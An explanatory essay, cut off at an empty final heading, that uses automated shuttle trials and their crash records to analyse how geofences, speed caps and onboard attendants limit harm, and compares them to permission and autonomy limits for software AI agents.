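# Capping an autonomous agent's capability by context, judged from automated shuttle trials

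## What does it mean to cap a system's capability by context?

A context cap limits what an automated system may do according to its place, its task or the conditions around it. A shuttle bus, for example, may be allowed to drive itself only around a single mapped loop, at 25 km/h or less. A software agent (an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions through tools, accounts or code) may be allowed to edit the files in one folder but not to send email. Any safety these limits provide comes from narrowing the job, because they don't make the system better at driving or editing.

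The shuttle is real, and its details come from the NTSB's *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle*, a brief by the US National Transportation Safety Board on a minor crash in Las Vegas in November 2017. The shuttle ran a 0.6-mile loop through downtown streets. Its planners used only right turns, which reduced conflicts with oncoming traffic, and the state licence kept it off the road in severe weather. The Volpe Center's *Cities Around the Country Are Piloting Low-Speed Automated Shuttles* (2018), from a research centre of the US Department of Transportation, counted more than 260 similar demonstrations and pilots across five continents by August 2018, some still at the planning stage. The vehicles held up to 15 people and typically cruised at about 10 mph (16 km/h). These trials provide a public record of what happens when people put a machine of modest competence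 among strangers and rely on limits to keep it harmless. Anyone deciding how much to let a software agent do faces a related problem.

### The operating domain

The operating domain of a system is the set of conditions its makers designed it to work in. Standards call it the operational design domain, or ODD. The usual definition comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) by SAE International, the engineering body whose terms most vehicle rules borrow. A vehicle's ODD usually covers roads, speed, weather, time of day and traffic. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley found much the same list in draft United Nations rules, which cover geographic limits, road type and speed limits, weather and lighting, and other road users. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that drives only inside a military base,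 in daylight, at no more than 25 mph.

A driving feature has a single operating domain, no matter how many variables define it, and works as designed only when all of them are within bounds. A shuttle designed for dry weather is outside its domain when it snows, even if it stays on its street.

A geofence is a boundary on a map, enforced by software, that a vehicle may not cross in automated mode. A speed cap is the highest speed a vehicle is permitted or able to reach in a given mode or stretch of route. A vehicle can measure its position and speed fairly directly, but weather and road markings are harder to measure. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) leaves the manufacturer to set the boundaries of the driving system's domain. It requires the system to recognise rain, snow, fog, light, time of day, lane markings and road category, and to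 anticipate when it is about to leave that domain. Under SAE's approach, a short stretch of faded lane lines need not count as an exit, and the system determines when a change is serious enough to require a fallback. The edge of the domain therefore depends partly on the software's judgement, which can be wrong.

When the vehicle cannot continue, it falls back to a safe stop, which can be a halt in the lane, a move to the shoulder or a return to the depot. Vehicle rules call this the minimal risk condition, though GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft proposal to amend WP.29/2026/137 (UNR)* (2026) records a move in UN drafting towards the more modest term "mitigated" risk. Under the EU regulation, the vehicle should aim to slow no harder than 4 m/s², and it may set off again only after self-checks or an operator confirms that the cause is gone.

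Most shuttles also had an attendant, a trained person aboard who watches the vehicle and can stop or drive it. In Las Vegas, the attendant had emergency stop buttons and a hand-held controller that put the shuttle in manual mode. The attendant was there to back up the shuttle's limits, but could also use manual mode to go outside them, for instance by steering off the mapped path around a parked obstacle. The EU regulation gives the on-board operator less control. The operator may order a stop or confirm a manoeuvre while the vehicle stands still, but may not drive. If a fully automated vehicle allows manual driving for maintenance or recovery, the regulation limits that driving to 6 km/h. A vehicle designed to be driven manually at higher speeds counts as a different type and has a driver's seat.

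SAE's levels of automation run from 0 to 5, and Level 4 is the most relevant here. A Level 4 system does all the driving without human help inside a stated domain, and reaches a safe stop by itself if it has to. Level 5 is the same with no domain limits. You can tell little about a system's competence from a Level 4 label. Airport people movers have qualified for decades, because following a fixed course behind physical barriers requires so little of them. Having an attendant on board doesn't lower a test vehicle's level, since the level is based on what the makers intended the finished system to do.

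The University of York's *Defining the operating environment*, guidance for safety engineers, sets out the logic of the approach. The makers must show that the vehicle drives safely within the defined conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state or hands over to a human driver. If they cannot show that it is safe enough within the conditions, they may have to add restrictions until the existing system is safe enough for the conditions that remain.

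### Capability, permission and autonomy

The phrase "capping capability" is slightly misleading, because most context caps restrict the use of a system's capability without changing the capability itself. It is easy to confuse what a system can do, what it is allowed to do, and how much a person takes part while it does it.

The Las Vegas shuttle could physically turn left, and it could leave its route under manual control, but it was not permitted to do either on its own. For a software agent, a permission is a rule, enforced outside the model, that determines which actions the agent may take. The agent with one folder may well be able to write an excellent email, but it has no access to the mail server. The difference between ability and permission matters when a limit fails, because the system can then do whatever the limit was blocking. An agent that gains access to an email account may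 be dangerous because it is good at using it, whereas a shuttle that strays off its map is dangerous mainly because it drives badly there.

Permission also differs from the operating domain. The domain describes where the design should work, and permission is the limit somebody enforces. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) separates the two in its formal definition of an agent's operating envelope, which has one term for the actions the agent may perform and another for the subject areas it may reason about. If permission is wider than the domain, nothing stops the system from getting into situations its makers never prepared it for. An owner who sets permission narrower than the domain gives up useful work for a margin of safety.

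The third factor is autonomy, which Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. They argue that developers can choose it separately from capability and environment. They take one imaginary agent, with a fixed model, fixed tools and a fixed request (a report on the economic impact of generative AI), and vary only the user's role. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the tasks, and can take over at any time. A consultant gives feedback on the agent's plans. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs a sign-off. An observer can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

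Their calculator example shows most clearly that capability and autonomy are separate. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has very narrow powers, but it may have high autonomy, running all day in the background with nobody watching. Another agent with many tools may ask its user before each step. SAE had similarly said of cars that the human's role and the operating domain are conceptually independent, and that the numbered levels combine them into one scale for simplicity.

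Capability and autonomy are not fully independent, and Feng and colleagues concede some of the ways they are linked. An agent that must seek approval for consequential actions, for example, needs enough competence to tell which actions are consequential. Low autonomy can also provide less safety than it seems to. If one agent can earn money by itself and another needs a user to click "approve" first, the two carry about the same risk when users click without reading. The distinction is still worth keeping because a context cap mainly affects what a system is permitted to do, while an attendant affects its autonomy, and shuttle trials usually had both at once.

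### Expected harm in three factors

A simple account of what these limits do multiplies three quantities:

$$\text{expected harm} = N \times p \times s$$

Here *N* is the number of actions the system takes, *p* is the chance that an action goes wrong, and *s* is the average severity when it does. An action might be a turn, a junction or a kilometre driven for a shuttle, and a file edit or a message sent for an agent. When actions differ a lot, the calculation is done separately for each kind and the results are added, so that a thousand harmless edits don't hide the risk of one ruinous payment.

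A geofence mostly lowers *p*, by keeping the vehicle on streets its makers have mapped and away from manoeuvres it handles badly. It also lowers *s* if it keeps the vehicle off fast roads, and *N* if it makes some trips impossible.

A speed cap lowers *s* because the energy of a moving vehicle grows with the square of its speed. A shuttle at 25 km/h carries a quarter of the energy it would have at 50 km/h. The cap also lowers *p*, because braking distance grows with the square of speed too. At a deceleration of 4 m/s², a vehicle needs about 6 metres to stop from 25 km/h and about 24 metres from 50 km/h, not counting reaction time.

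An attendant catches some of the system's errors before they do damage but doesn't change how often it makes them. If the attendant catches a share *c* of the errors, the chance of an uncaught error falls from *p* to *p*(1 − *c*). But *c* depends on the attendant's attention, which may lapse when a slow vehicle that rarely errs gives them little to do.

The same factors apply to the office agent. Taking away its email sets *N* to zero for that kind of action. Confining its edits to a single folder limits *s*, and backing up the folder limits it further. A person who approves each change has the same role as the attendant. IMDA, the Singapore regulator behind a governance framework for AI agents, lists the scope of an agent's actions, their reversibility and the agent's autonomy among the factors that determine its risk. These correspond loosely to which actions count toward *N*, to *s*, and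 to the chance that someone catches a mistake. The government announcement from MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, treats limits on autonomy and limits on access to tools and data as separate controls.

Some rules limit *N* alone, regardless of context. The EU let driverless vehicles onto the market in 2022 under a small-series scheme, with at most 1,500 registrations of each type a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifts that limit for automated parking, the first use to be exempted. The Commission's stated reasons were that the products were ready and the steering and braking rules had been updated. Although parking happens at very low speed in a confined place, the Commission did not present the exemption as a trade of tight context for large numbers.

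The formula also shows where a cap is weakest. Suppose a system spends a small share *q* of its actions outside its domain, through a bad map, a misjudged sensor reading or a person's override. Then

$$\text{expected harm} = N\,[(1-q)\,p_{in}\,s_{in} + q\,p_{out}\,s_{out}]$$

In an invented example, one action in 10,000 goes wrong inside the domain, with severity 1, and one in 100 goes wrong outside it, with severity 50. If one action in 1,000 happens outside, those actions account for about five-sixths of the expected harm. The better a cap works inside the boundary, the larger the share of the remaining risk at the edge. A boundary failure is harm or malfunction that arises because a system leaves its operating domain or is wrong about being inside it. Preventing such failures depends partly on detection, in software as well as in vehicles. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*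 (2026), which borrows the concept of an operating domain from vehicles, calls for an agent to recognise when a request lies outside its assessed domain and then halt, refuse or escalate.

### What would count as evidence

A system can have a good safety record simply by doing very little, since even a shuttle locked in its garage has an expected harm of zero. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a software agent with a narrow scope is easier to control and less able to cause harm, but far less general-purpose. A safety assessment therefore has to measure harm against work done, per kilometre, per passenger or per finished task.

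The choice of comparison matters even more. Under the EU regulation, a risk is unreasonable if it exceeds that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the operating domain. Under the global rules that the UN adopted in June 2026, performance must be at least as good as a competent human driver's, as UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). These are sensible tests of whether a vehicle should be on the road, but poor tests of a context cap. A human driver would also do very well on a quiet loop at 16 km/h, so a comparison made inside the domain cancels out whatever the domain contributed. Measuring the cap's effect requires comparing the same system under different limits, or at least similar systems whose limits differ.

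Trials would support context caps if harm per kilometre was rarer or milder under tight limits than under loose ones, and rose when an operator widened the route or raised the speed without changing the software. Records of vehicles that detected the edge of their operating domain and stopped without hurting anyone would support both the claim that caps reduce harm and the explanation of how they do so.

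Several findings would count against context-based limits. Serious harm might cluster at the boundary. The limits might themselves cause injuries, for example when a sudden stop throws a standing passenger. Operators, users or bystanders might also routinely defeat or avoid a limit (a workaround), in which case the actual cap would differ from the written one.

Attendants make trial results harder to interpret. If a shuttle has a clean record but its attendant stepped in twice a day, the credit may belong to the attendant, and only a log of interventions can resolve the question. The results are also uncertain because the numbers are small. A trial that covers 100,000 miles without a serious injury is still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as one in every 33,000 miles.

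## How is an automated shuttle held to its route and speed?

Most of the work of confining a shuttle happens before it carries passengers, and much of it is ordinary route planning. The Las Vegas trial illustrates each step, from choosing the streets to having the attendant take over.

### Choosing the streets

With input from the city, three organisations planned the Las Vegas route: Navya, the French manufacturer; Keolis, the transit company that ran the service; and AAA, the motoring association that sponsored it. According to the NTSB, they laid out the 0.6-mile loop and an alternative that reached Las Vegas Boulevard, both with right turns only.

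Oncoming traffic is one reason to avoid left turns. *Lessons learned from setting up a demonstration site with autonomous shuttle operation* (Anund, Ludovic and colleagues, 2022) describes trials in Brussels, Linköping and Turin, where traffic keeps to the right. Left turns there were also difficult because the shuttles coped badly with a vehicle arriving from their right. The paper calls for traffic lights or a safe stopping point wherever a shuttle has to turn left or drive straight across a junction.

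A shuttle on a loop of right turns may still have to drive straight across some junctions. Six of the eight intersections on the Las Vegas route had traffic lights, according to the Volpe Center report *Low-Speed Automated Shuttles* (Cregger, Dawes and colleagues, 2018). Radio equipment sent the shuttle the current phase of each light, so it did not have to rely on its cameras to tell red from green.

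The right-turn rule was the planners' choice, since other operators required more of similar vehicles. Mcity (2018), a research partnership at the University of Michigan, ran two Navya shuttles on a campus route and listed unprotected left turns among the situations to prepare for. Its route criteria were traffic no faster than 25 mph, slopes no steeper than 10%, and stretches short enough that a slow shuttle would not cause a jam. The loop's one-mile length had little to do with safety. It was meant to keep the average wait to five minutes with the two shuttles Mcity could afford to run at a time.

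Planners can also change the street to suit the shuttle. Cregger and colleagues mention new signs, clearer lane markings, paving and the removal of blind spots. Anund and colleagues would rather see manufacturers build shuttles that can handle existing roads, but concede that some changes to the roads are necessary for now.

### Mapping them and fixing the path

The Las Vegas shuttle mapped its route with its eight lidars, which measure distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses, and two stereoscopic cameras. They recorded road markings, kerbs, stop lines, signals, signs, slopes, curves and fixed objects such as buildings. At Mcity, staff made the mapping drives slowly, in the evening or at night, with a police escort for the first ones. In the owner's manual for a later version of the shuttle, Navya (2019) instructs operators to update the map after any change to the road layout,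 markings, signs or lights, before service resumes.

Engineers then define the path on top of the map. Navya's manual calls it the "reference path", a bounded area containing all the roads the shuttle may drive on. It also includes the speeds, stops, rights of way and traffic lights. The geofence and the speed caps are therefore in the same set of instructions, which the shuttle uses as it drives.

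Some shuttles are held to their path more tightly than others. The Las Vegas shuttle could not deviate from its path in automated mode. The 2019 manual shows a "comfort zone" around the path, where the newer shuttle can choose its own line and avoid an obstacle. On the Solvay campus in Brussels, the shuttles had nine fixed stops but no fixed route, and took the shortest way along mapped roads to whichever stop the attendant entered.

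A fixed path makes a shuttle predictable because it leaves the software little to decide except speed. Planners can walk the whole path in advance and inspect every junction and crossing. People who use the street every day can learn where the shuttle will go, but not necessarily how close it will come before stopping. The truck driver in the Las Vegas collision misjudged that distance.

### What the speed cap does

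The Las Vegas shuttle was allowed to travel at up to 25 km/h but in practice went much slower. Elsewhere caps varied by site and by stretch of road. In Linköping they ranged from 6 to 16 km/h along a single route, and the limit in a car-free park in Brussels was 12 km/h. A year-long trial at La Trobe University in Melbourne found that a maximum of 18 km/h ensured effective braking, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deploy Automated Shuttle Systems with Initial Low Operating Speeds* (2023). Above 30 km/h, the strength of the vehicle's structure and whiplash among passengers also became concerns.

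The distance a vehicle needs to stop has two parts, the distance it covers before the brakes act and the distance it covers while braking:

$$d = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Here *v* is speed, *t* is the system's reaction time, assumed to be half a second, and *a* is deceleration, assumed to be 3 m/s², the threshold above which a stop counts as hard braking in the European shuttle data. Reaction distance grows in proportion to speed, while braking distance and kinetic energy (½*mv*²) grow with its square.

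Energy by itself doesn't tell you what happens to a person the vehicle hits. For that, the best recent US evidence comes from Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, who analysed 202 crashes in which the front of a passenger vehicle struck a pedestrian aged 16 or over. Crash databases contain too many severe cases, so they weighted theirs to match national figures. They then fitted a curve for the risk of serious or fatal injury. For a pedestrian of average age and a vehicle of average front height, it reduces to

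$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,0.460 - 0.091(v - 42.79)}}$$

with *v* as the impact speed in km/h. The table applies these formulas at three speeds. The energy column assumes a loaded shuttle of 3,000 kg, which is within the typical range that Cregger and colleagues give.

| Speed | Reaction distance | Braking distance | Total | Energy | Risk of serious or fatal injury if the vehicle hits a pedestrian at this speed |
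|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 km/h | 1.7 m | 1.9 m | 3.5 m | 17 kJ | 4% |
| 25 km/h | 3.5 m | 8.0 m | 11.5 m | 72 kJ | 11% |
| 50 km/h | 6.9 m | 32.2 m | 39.1 m | 289 kJ | 55% |

The last column understates the benefit of the cap, because a slower vehicle also loses more of its speed before impact. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead. At 12 km/h the shuttle stops with more than 6 metres to spare. At 25 km/h it hits the pedestrian at about 11 km/h, with around a 3% risk of serious injury. At 50 km/h it has barely begun to brake and hits the pedestrian at about 48 km/h, with around a 50% risk.

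Road-safety researchers often treat an impact speed as "safe" if it carries no more than a 10% risk of serious injury. Monfort and Mueller put that threshold at 24 km/h, almost exactly the Las Vegas shuttle's maximum. *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024), from their employer, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, gives a 32% risk at 25 mph (40 km/h), which was the posted limit for everyone else on the street where the collision happened.

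These figures come from cars, SUVs and pickups, and shuttles have taller fronts than most cars. Height matters much less at low speed. The risk reached 10% at 25 km/h for a car of median height and at 23 km/h for a median pickup, but at 56 km/h the risks were 52% and 91%. Under a low speed cap, a tall vehicle's height therefore probably adds little harm, although nobody in the sample was hit by a shuttle. The estimate for 12 km/h is also less certain than it looks, because only a quarter of the crashes happened below 19 km/h. The study excluded children.

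The speed cap also has to suit the sensors' range. The lidars in Las Vegas had a range of 40 metres under ideal conditions. At 50 km/h, the shuttle would need about 39 metres to stop without braking hard, plus the 3 metres it was supposed to leave in front of an obstacle, so it would have to start reacting to some obstacles before its lidars could detect them. At 25 km/h it needs less than 15 metres in all, which leaves room for a late detection or a wet road.

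### Checking position and stopping for obstacles

A geofence is only as accurate as the software's estimate of the shuttle's position. The Las Vegas shuttle drew on several sources for that estimate. A satellite receiver gave its position, with corrections from a ground station (Mcity, which ran its own station, wanted accuracy of 1–2 cm). Wheel sensors estimated how far it had moved, and an inertial unit measured its acceleration and rate of turn. The lidars compared the surroundings with the map. The shuttle also continuously checked that a stop sign or a slope was where the map placed it.

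These sources partly compensate for one another. When the satellite signal weakens, as it does under trees, wheel sensors can be used to estimate the shuttle's position from its last known one. But Anund and colleagues found that poorer positioning also affected a shuttle's speed. Lidar needs fixed landmarks, and buildings are better than trees, which grow and move in the wind. On routes with too few landmarks, some brands needed panels of about 1 by 1.5 metres beside the road.

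The shuttle was supposed to stop 3 metres short of anything in its path. According to Navya, on the day of the collision it detected the truck at 45 metres, began to slow at 30 metres and had almost stopped at 3.1 metres. Even from its full speed of 25 km/h, stopping over those roughly 27 metres takes an average deceleration of about 0.9 m/s², far gentler than hard braking.

Cregger and colleagues reported that shuttles of the time had little or no ability to classify objects, so they might respond in the same way to a pedestrian, a flock of birds or a bag in the wind. A single rule for all obstacles suits such a vehicle. Anund and colleagues describe a "safety bubble" around the shuttle that grows as it speeds up. Anything inside the bubble makes the shuttle slow down or stop, including a car parked beside the path with its wheels turned out. Because the bubble is smaller at lower speeds,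 a slower shuttle can use a narrow street more easily.

The shuttle stops if a car is parked in its path. The software controls speed along a line, and when something blocks that line, the only safe speed is zero. To pass the car, the shuttle would have to determine that it was parked and not just waiting, judge a gap in oncoming traffic, and cross into the other lane. That would reintroduce the conflict with oncoming vehicles that the planners had avoided by using only right turns.

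Manufacturers have since loosened this restriction. Some of the shuttles that Anund and colleagues describe stop and compare alternatives before passing an obstacle, others overtake without stopping, and some ask a human operator for permission. Each approach makes the shuttle more useful on a real street, but planners can no longer inspect its exact path in advance and have to trust the software to choose a new one.

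### Handing over to the attendant

In Las Vegas, when an obstacle did not move, the attendant drove around it and then returned the shuttle to its path. This was common elsewhere too, and the U.S. Department of Transportation (2025) lists the need for an attendant to drive past obstacles among the lessons from shuttle projects.

The attendant switched the shuttle to manual mode by pressing an "operator presence" button on the hand-held controller. Letting go of the control button applied the emergency brake. Returning to automated mode took two buttons. The attendant also used the controller for routine jobs away from the route, such as loading the shuttle onto a tow truck and moving it around the storage yard. Mcity kept its shuttles in a bay close to the route to reduce this manual driving.

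In manual mode, the map no longer confines the vehicle. Navya's manual then treats the operator as the driver, responsible for the vehicle's movements and for adjusting its speed to the conditions. The operator's training and skill replace some of the software limits. Mcity required attendants to complete at least three two-hour sessions of manual driving and four of automated operation on a closed track, take an examination, and practise on the route for two weeks. After that, they had to practise manual driving at least once a quarter.

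The emergency stop buttons on the wall took much less skill to use. Pressing one turned off the motor, applied three types of brake and switched on the hazard lights. Staff at Navya's control centre in Lyon could also monitor the shuttle at any hour. In principle they could have driven it remotely, but they never did, because the network delay would have made that unsafe.

### Who set the limits, and what enforced them

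No single body designed this set of limits. The table lists the main ones in Las Vegas, based on the NTSB's account and, for the maximum speed, also on Navya's manual.

| Limit | Who set it | What enforced it |
|---|---|---|
| Loop with right turns only | Navya, Keolis and AAA, with the city | Software, through the mapped path |
| 25 km/h maximum | Navya, as the vehicle's top speed | Software |
| Stop 3 m from obstacles | Navya | Software |
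| Attendant aboard | Navya, AAA and the city | Staffing by Keolis |
| No highways, residential areas, or unpaved or unmarked roads | State of Nevada | The licence, and in effect the map |
| No fog, snow or ice | State of Nevada | The licence, and the people running the service |
| Crash reports within 24 hours; export or destruction after the trial | Federal regulator | Import conditions |

Nevada's licence allowed the shuttle to run at night and in rain. It confined the shuttle to urban areas but excluded "complex urban environments". The route ran through a downtown with mixed traffic and many pedestrians, so someone had to judge whether it counted as complex. Nevada had also just changed its law to let a fully autonomous vehicle run without a human operator inside, provided it could reach a safe stop by itself. The attendant was aboard because the companies and the city wanted one.

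Federal rules applied because the shuttle had no steering wheel or pedals and so could not meet US vehicle standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration let Keolis import it temporarily, until October 2018. Keolis had to report crashes, near misses and "difficult edge cases", and obey all state and city requirements. Running in snow would therefore have broken both the federal terms and the state licence, but neither could physically prevent it.

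Legal limits on where a shuttle may drive are fairly easy to turn into software. If the map has no highways, the shuttle cannot drive itself onto one. Weather limits are harder, because they usually depend on a person noticing the conditions and ending the service. Mcity told its attendants to shut down when the windscreen wipers had to run continuously. In its manual, Navya tells operators to stop in heavy rain, fog, ice, snow, frost or strong winds, and whenever the temperature falls below −10°C. It disclaims responsibility for any damage or injury if they continue.

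## How much harm did the capped shuttles cause?

Public records contain few shuttle crashes and very few injuries. But the shuttles have driven so little that a much more dangerous vehicle could have had the same record.

### The crash and injury counts

Since June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies in the United States to report certain crashes of automated vehicles. Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, sorted 1,493 of these crashes from July 2021 to June 2025. In each one, the automated driving system was running at some point in the 30 seconds before impact, so a crash counts even if a person had just taken over. Only 15 of the crashes involved shuttles, compared with 1,437 that involved light vehicles (the class that includes robotaxis), 37 that involved heavy vehicles, and 4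 that involved prototypes with Level 3 automation.

Fifteen crashes are about 1% of the total. That is a good record only if shuttles drove more than 1% of the distance, and NHTSA's analysis doesn't include distances. They probably drove less. EasyMile, a French manufacturer, says its shuttles had driven 1.5 million km (about 930,000 miles) in autonomous mode by 2023, across more than 300 locations worldwide. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, now drives more than four times that distance in a week. Per mile, shuttles may well have crashed more often than robotaxis despite their lower speed.

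Wiacek breaks the crashes down by type only for light vehicles. Rear-end collisions were the most common type, at 31%, and in 97% of them another vehicle ran into the automated one. The automated vehicle was stationary in 78% of those crashes with no safety driver aboard and 68% with one. Across all crash types, it was stationary in about 60% of the crashes that happened while the system was driving.

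The known shuttle crashes often involve another vehicle hitting the shuttle. In Las Vegas, a truck backed into a shuttle that had been stationary for 11 seconds. According to the AI Incident Database's *Autonomous Beep shuttle bus driving system*, a Tesla ran into the back of a shuttle during a US Department of Transportation demonstration in Washington in January 2026, after its driver made an illegal lane change. Nobody was hurt in either case. A speed cap can do little to prevent such crashes, because it can't slow a vehicle that has already stopped. An automated vehicle counted as stationary may still be partly responsible, for example if it braked sharply for no visible reason a second before the car behind hit it.

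The fullest European record comes from SHOW, an EU-funded project that the public transport association UITP coordinated from 2020 to 2024. UITP's *SHOW Supporting Automation in Public Transport* (2026) reports 72 vehicles, 24 trials and 166,383 passengers. *Impacts of Automated Shuttles on Traffic Safety* (Sekadakis, Ziakopoulos and colleagues, 2024) lists ten minor accidents at seven sites and two very minor injuries, both to safety drivers.

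They attribute most of the accidents to interactions with human drivers rather than to failures of the automation. That fits the car that pulled out of a parking space in Karlsruhe, the car that reversed in Klagenfurt and the failed overtaking manoeuvre in Crest. The accident in Salzburg is an exception, because a shuttle in automated mode steered into the oncoming lane, which a fixed path is supposed to make impossible. The three Finnish accidents included an early departure from a stop and a sudden halt, and at least one happened under manual control.

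UITP concludes that the project showed automated vehicles can improve road safety. Ten accidents and two injuries can't support that conclusion without the distance the shuttles travelled and comparable rates for ordinary buses or cars.

### How far the shuttles drove

The Las Vegas shuttle ran for 1,515 hours over its year and carried 32,827 riders, according to AAA figures quoted by the NTSB. If it had driven constantly at its speed cap of 25 km/h, it would have covered about 37,900 km (23,500 miles). It made stops and usually drove well below the cap, so the actual distance must be considerably lower.

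Other single trials were smaller still. Golchin, Grandhi and colleagues (2024), in *UNC Charlotte Autonomous Shuttle Pilot Study*, report 825 trips on a 2.2-mile campus route in North Carolina, or about 1,800 miles in six months. *Automated shuttle services in public transport* (2020) reports 5,000 km for a six-month Norwegian pilot and 9,300 km for two shuttles that took visitors to a beach at Fornebu, in Oslo, over one summer. Flötteröd, Karnahl and colleagues report a larger total for three German sites in the SHOW project, where twelve shuttles drove about 107,000 km and carried 40,000 passengers.

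Companies have the largest totals, such as EasyMile's 1.5 million km. The South Korean firm Autonomous A2Z had reached 1,023,355 km by May 2026, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Autonomous A2Z surpasses 1 million km with Level 4 driverless shuttle ROii* (2026). But its ROii shuttle had carried only 10,132 passengers by then, one for every 101 km of the company's total, so much of that distance was presumably testing or driving by other vehicles.

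An injury rate for shuttles as a class is hard to calculate from this evidence, because NHTSA's crash counts don't include the distance travelled and the companies report distances without injury counts.

### Why few injuries prove little

Suppose injury crashes happen independently, at a constant rate of *λ* per mile. The chance of having none in *n* miles is then

$$P(0) = e^{-\lambda n}$$

To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5% and solve for *λ*:

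$$\lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After *n* miles with no events, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were any higher, there would be less than a one-in-twenty chance of seeing no events in that many miles.

Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the Las Vegas shuttle injured anyone. If it didn't, and if it drove the full 23,500 miles, the upper bound is one injury crash per 7,800 miles, or about 130 per million miles.

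Waymo's safety figures can be used to estimate how often human drivers now have crashes with injuries. The company estimates that its cars, which drive just over 4 million miles a week, have thirteen fewer such crashes each week than typical drivers would over the same distance. Typical drivers must therefore have at least thirteen, or about 3 per million miles. Waymo has an interest in the result, and its estimate is for the cities where it operates, but even a 50% error wouldn't change what follows.

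The Las Vegas bound is more than 40 times this human rate, so a year without an injury crash doesn't rule out a shuttle that injures people 40 times as often as an ordinary driver. Nor does it show that the shuttle was better than a human, because typical drivers would average 0.07 injury crashes over the same 23,500 miles and have a 93% chance of none.

The table shows the same calculation for the other distances. The calculation assumes that no injury crashes happened anywhere, which is more favorable to the shuttles than the evidence supports.

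| Trial or fleet | Distance (miles) | 95% upper bound on injury crashes per million miles, if there were none | Injury crashes expected from typical drivers over the same distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNC Charlotte | 1,800 | 1,650 | 0.005 |
| Norwegian six-month pilot | 3,100 | 970 | 0.01 |
| Fornebu, Oslo | 5,800 | 520 | 0.02 |
| Las Vegas | 23,500 at most | 130 at least | 0.07 |
| Three German sites | 66,500 | 45 | 0.2 |
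| Autonomous A2Z, all vehicles | 636,000 | 4.7 | 1.9 |
| EasyMile, to 2023 | 932,000 | 3.2 | 2.8 |

A shuttle would need to drive about a million miles without an injury crash to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no worse than a typical driver. The Las Vegas service would take more than 40 years to cover that distance. Serious-injury crashes are rarer, so the same test for them would take longer. Waymo's estimate of one fewer serious-injury crash every eight days implies a human rate of at least 0.2 per million miles. Showing that a shuttle was no worse than that would take roughly 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash, or almost 600 years of the Las Vegas service.

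Pooling the trials improves the estimate but still leaves a wide range. These figures don't include a total distance for SHOW. If its other sites drove as far per passenger as the German ones, the whole project covered roughly 277,000 miles. Two injuries over that distance would be about 7 per million miles, with a 95% interval from 0.9 to 26, or from less than a third of the human rate to almost nine times it. The injuries were also so minor that two human drivers might not have reported them.

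The upper bound is slightly more reassuring when measured by passenger trips. If none of the 166,383 SHOW passengers was hurt, the upper bound on the injury rate is one in about 55,000 rides. This figure does not cover pedestrians or people in other vehicles.

All of these calculations assume a constant rate, which suits a stable product better than a series of prototypes. Strictly speaking, a manufacturer that changes its software every few months has to either start counting miles again or argue that the old miles still apply to the new version.

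### Attendants, easy routes and reporting rules

Even a long record without harm wouldn't show that the context caps were the reason, because almost all the shuttles also had an attendant aboard. UITP identifies only two SHOW sites that carried passengers without one, both industrial sites in France. At the smaller site, in Escrennes, two shuttles carried just over 3,000 passengers in five months.

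Operators took over in the situations where the automation was most likely to hurt someone. Golchin and colleagues describe a shuttle at UNC Charlotte that drove at up to 12 mph among buses, cyclists, e-scooters and golf carts. Its operators took control when it lost its positioning signal, when another vehicle blocked its way, in heavy rain or fog, and sometimes because children, elderly people or disabled people were nearby. Some of these interventions only kept the service moving. Others may have prevented an injury, but we can't know what would have happened without the operator.

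Attendants could have a large effect on the crash rate. If they catch 90% of the errors that would otherwise cause a crash, the same shuttle would crash ten times as often without them.

Robotaxis are a poor comparison for the same reason. Among the light vehicles in Wiacek's data, the share of crashes with no safety driver aboard rose from 5% in 2021 to 89% in the first half of 2025. Comparing the shuttle crashes with these would mostly be comparing supervised vehicles with unsupervised ones, and the vehicles also differ in speed and route.

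The routes were also easier than the average city street. *CASSI Program Development* (Searcy and Good, 2025) describes North Carolina's shuttle programme, which operated on two university campuses, at a national memorial and in a town park. Federal permission limited each vehicle to a specific route and a maximum of 12 mph. Service often stopped for bad weather, technical faults and flat batteries, so a disproportionate share of the programme's miles were driven in decent weather with the vehicle working properly.

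An easy route is part of what a context cap is supposed to provide, so in one sense it isn't a confounder. But Waymo's human benchmark comes from ordinary city driving, and a person driving at 12 mph around a park would injure far fewer people than a typical city driver.

Strict reporting rules, like those Keolis had to follow in Las Vegas, bias the numbers the other way. The collision there scraped a fibreglass panel and a tyre, yet it led to a federal investigation. An NTSB official said in Bus & Motorcoach News' *Autonomous shuttle collision blamed on human error* that the agency would not normally investigate a collision that minor. Many similar scrapes between two human drivers never enter any database, so a raw comparison makes shuttles look more crash-prone than they are. NHTSA also revised its reporting order in April 2025, near the end of the period Wiacek studied, so the count may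 not be fully consistent throughout.

Attendants and easy routes make the automation look safer, while strict reporting makes it look more dangerous. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out, and no trial measured how large they were.

### Speed or place?

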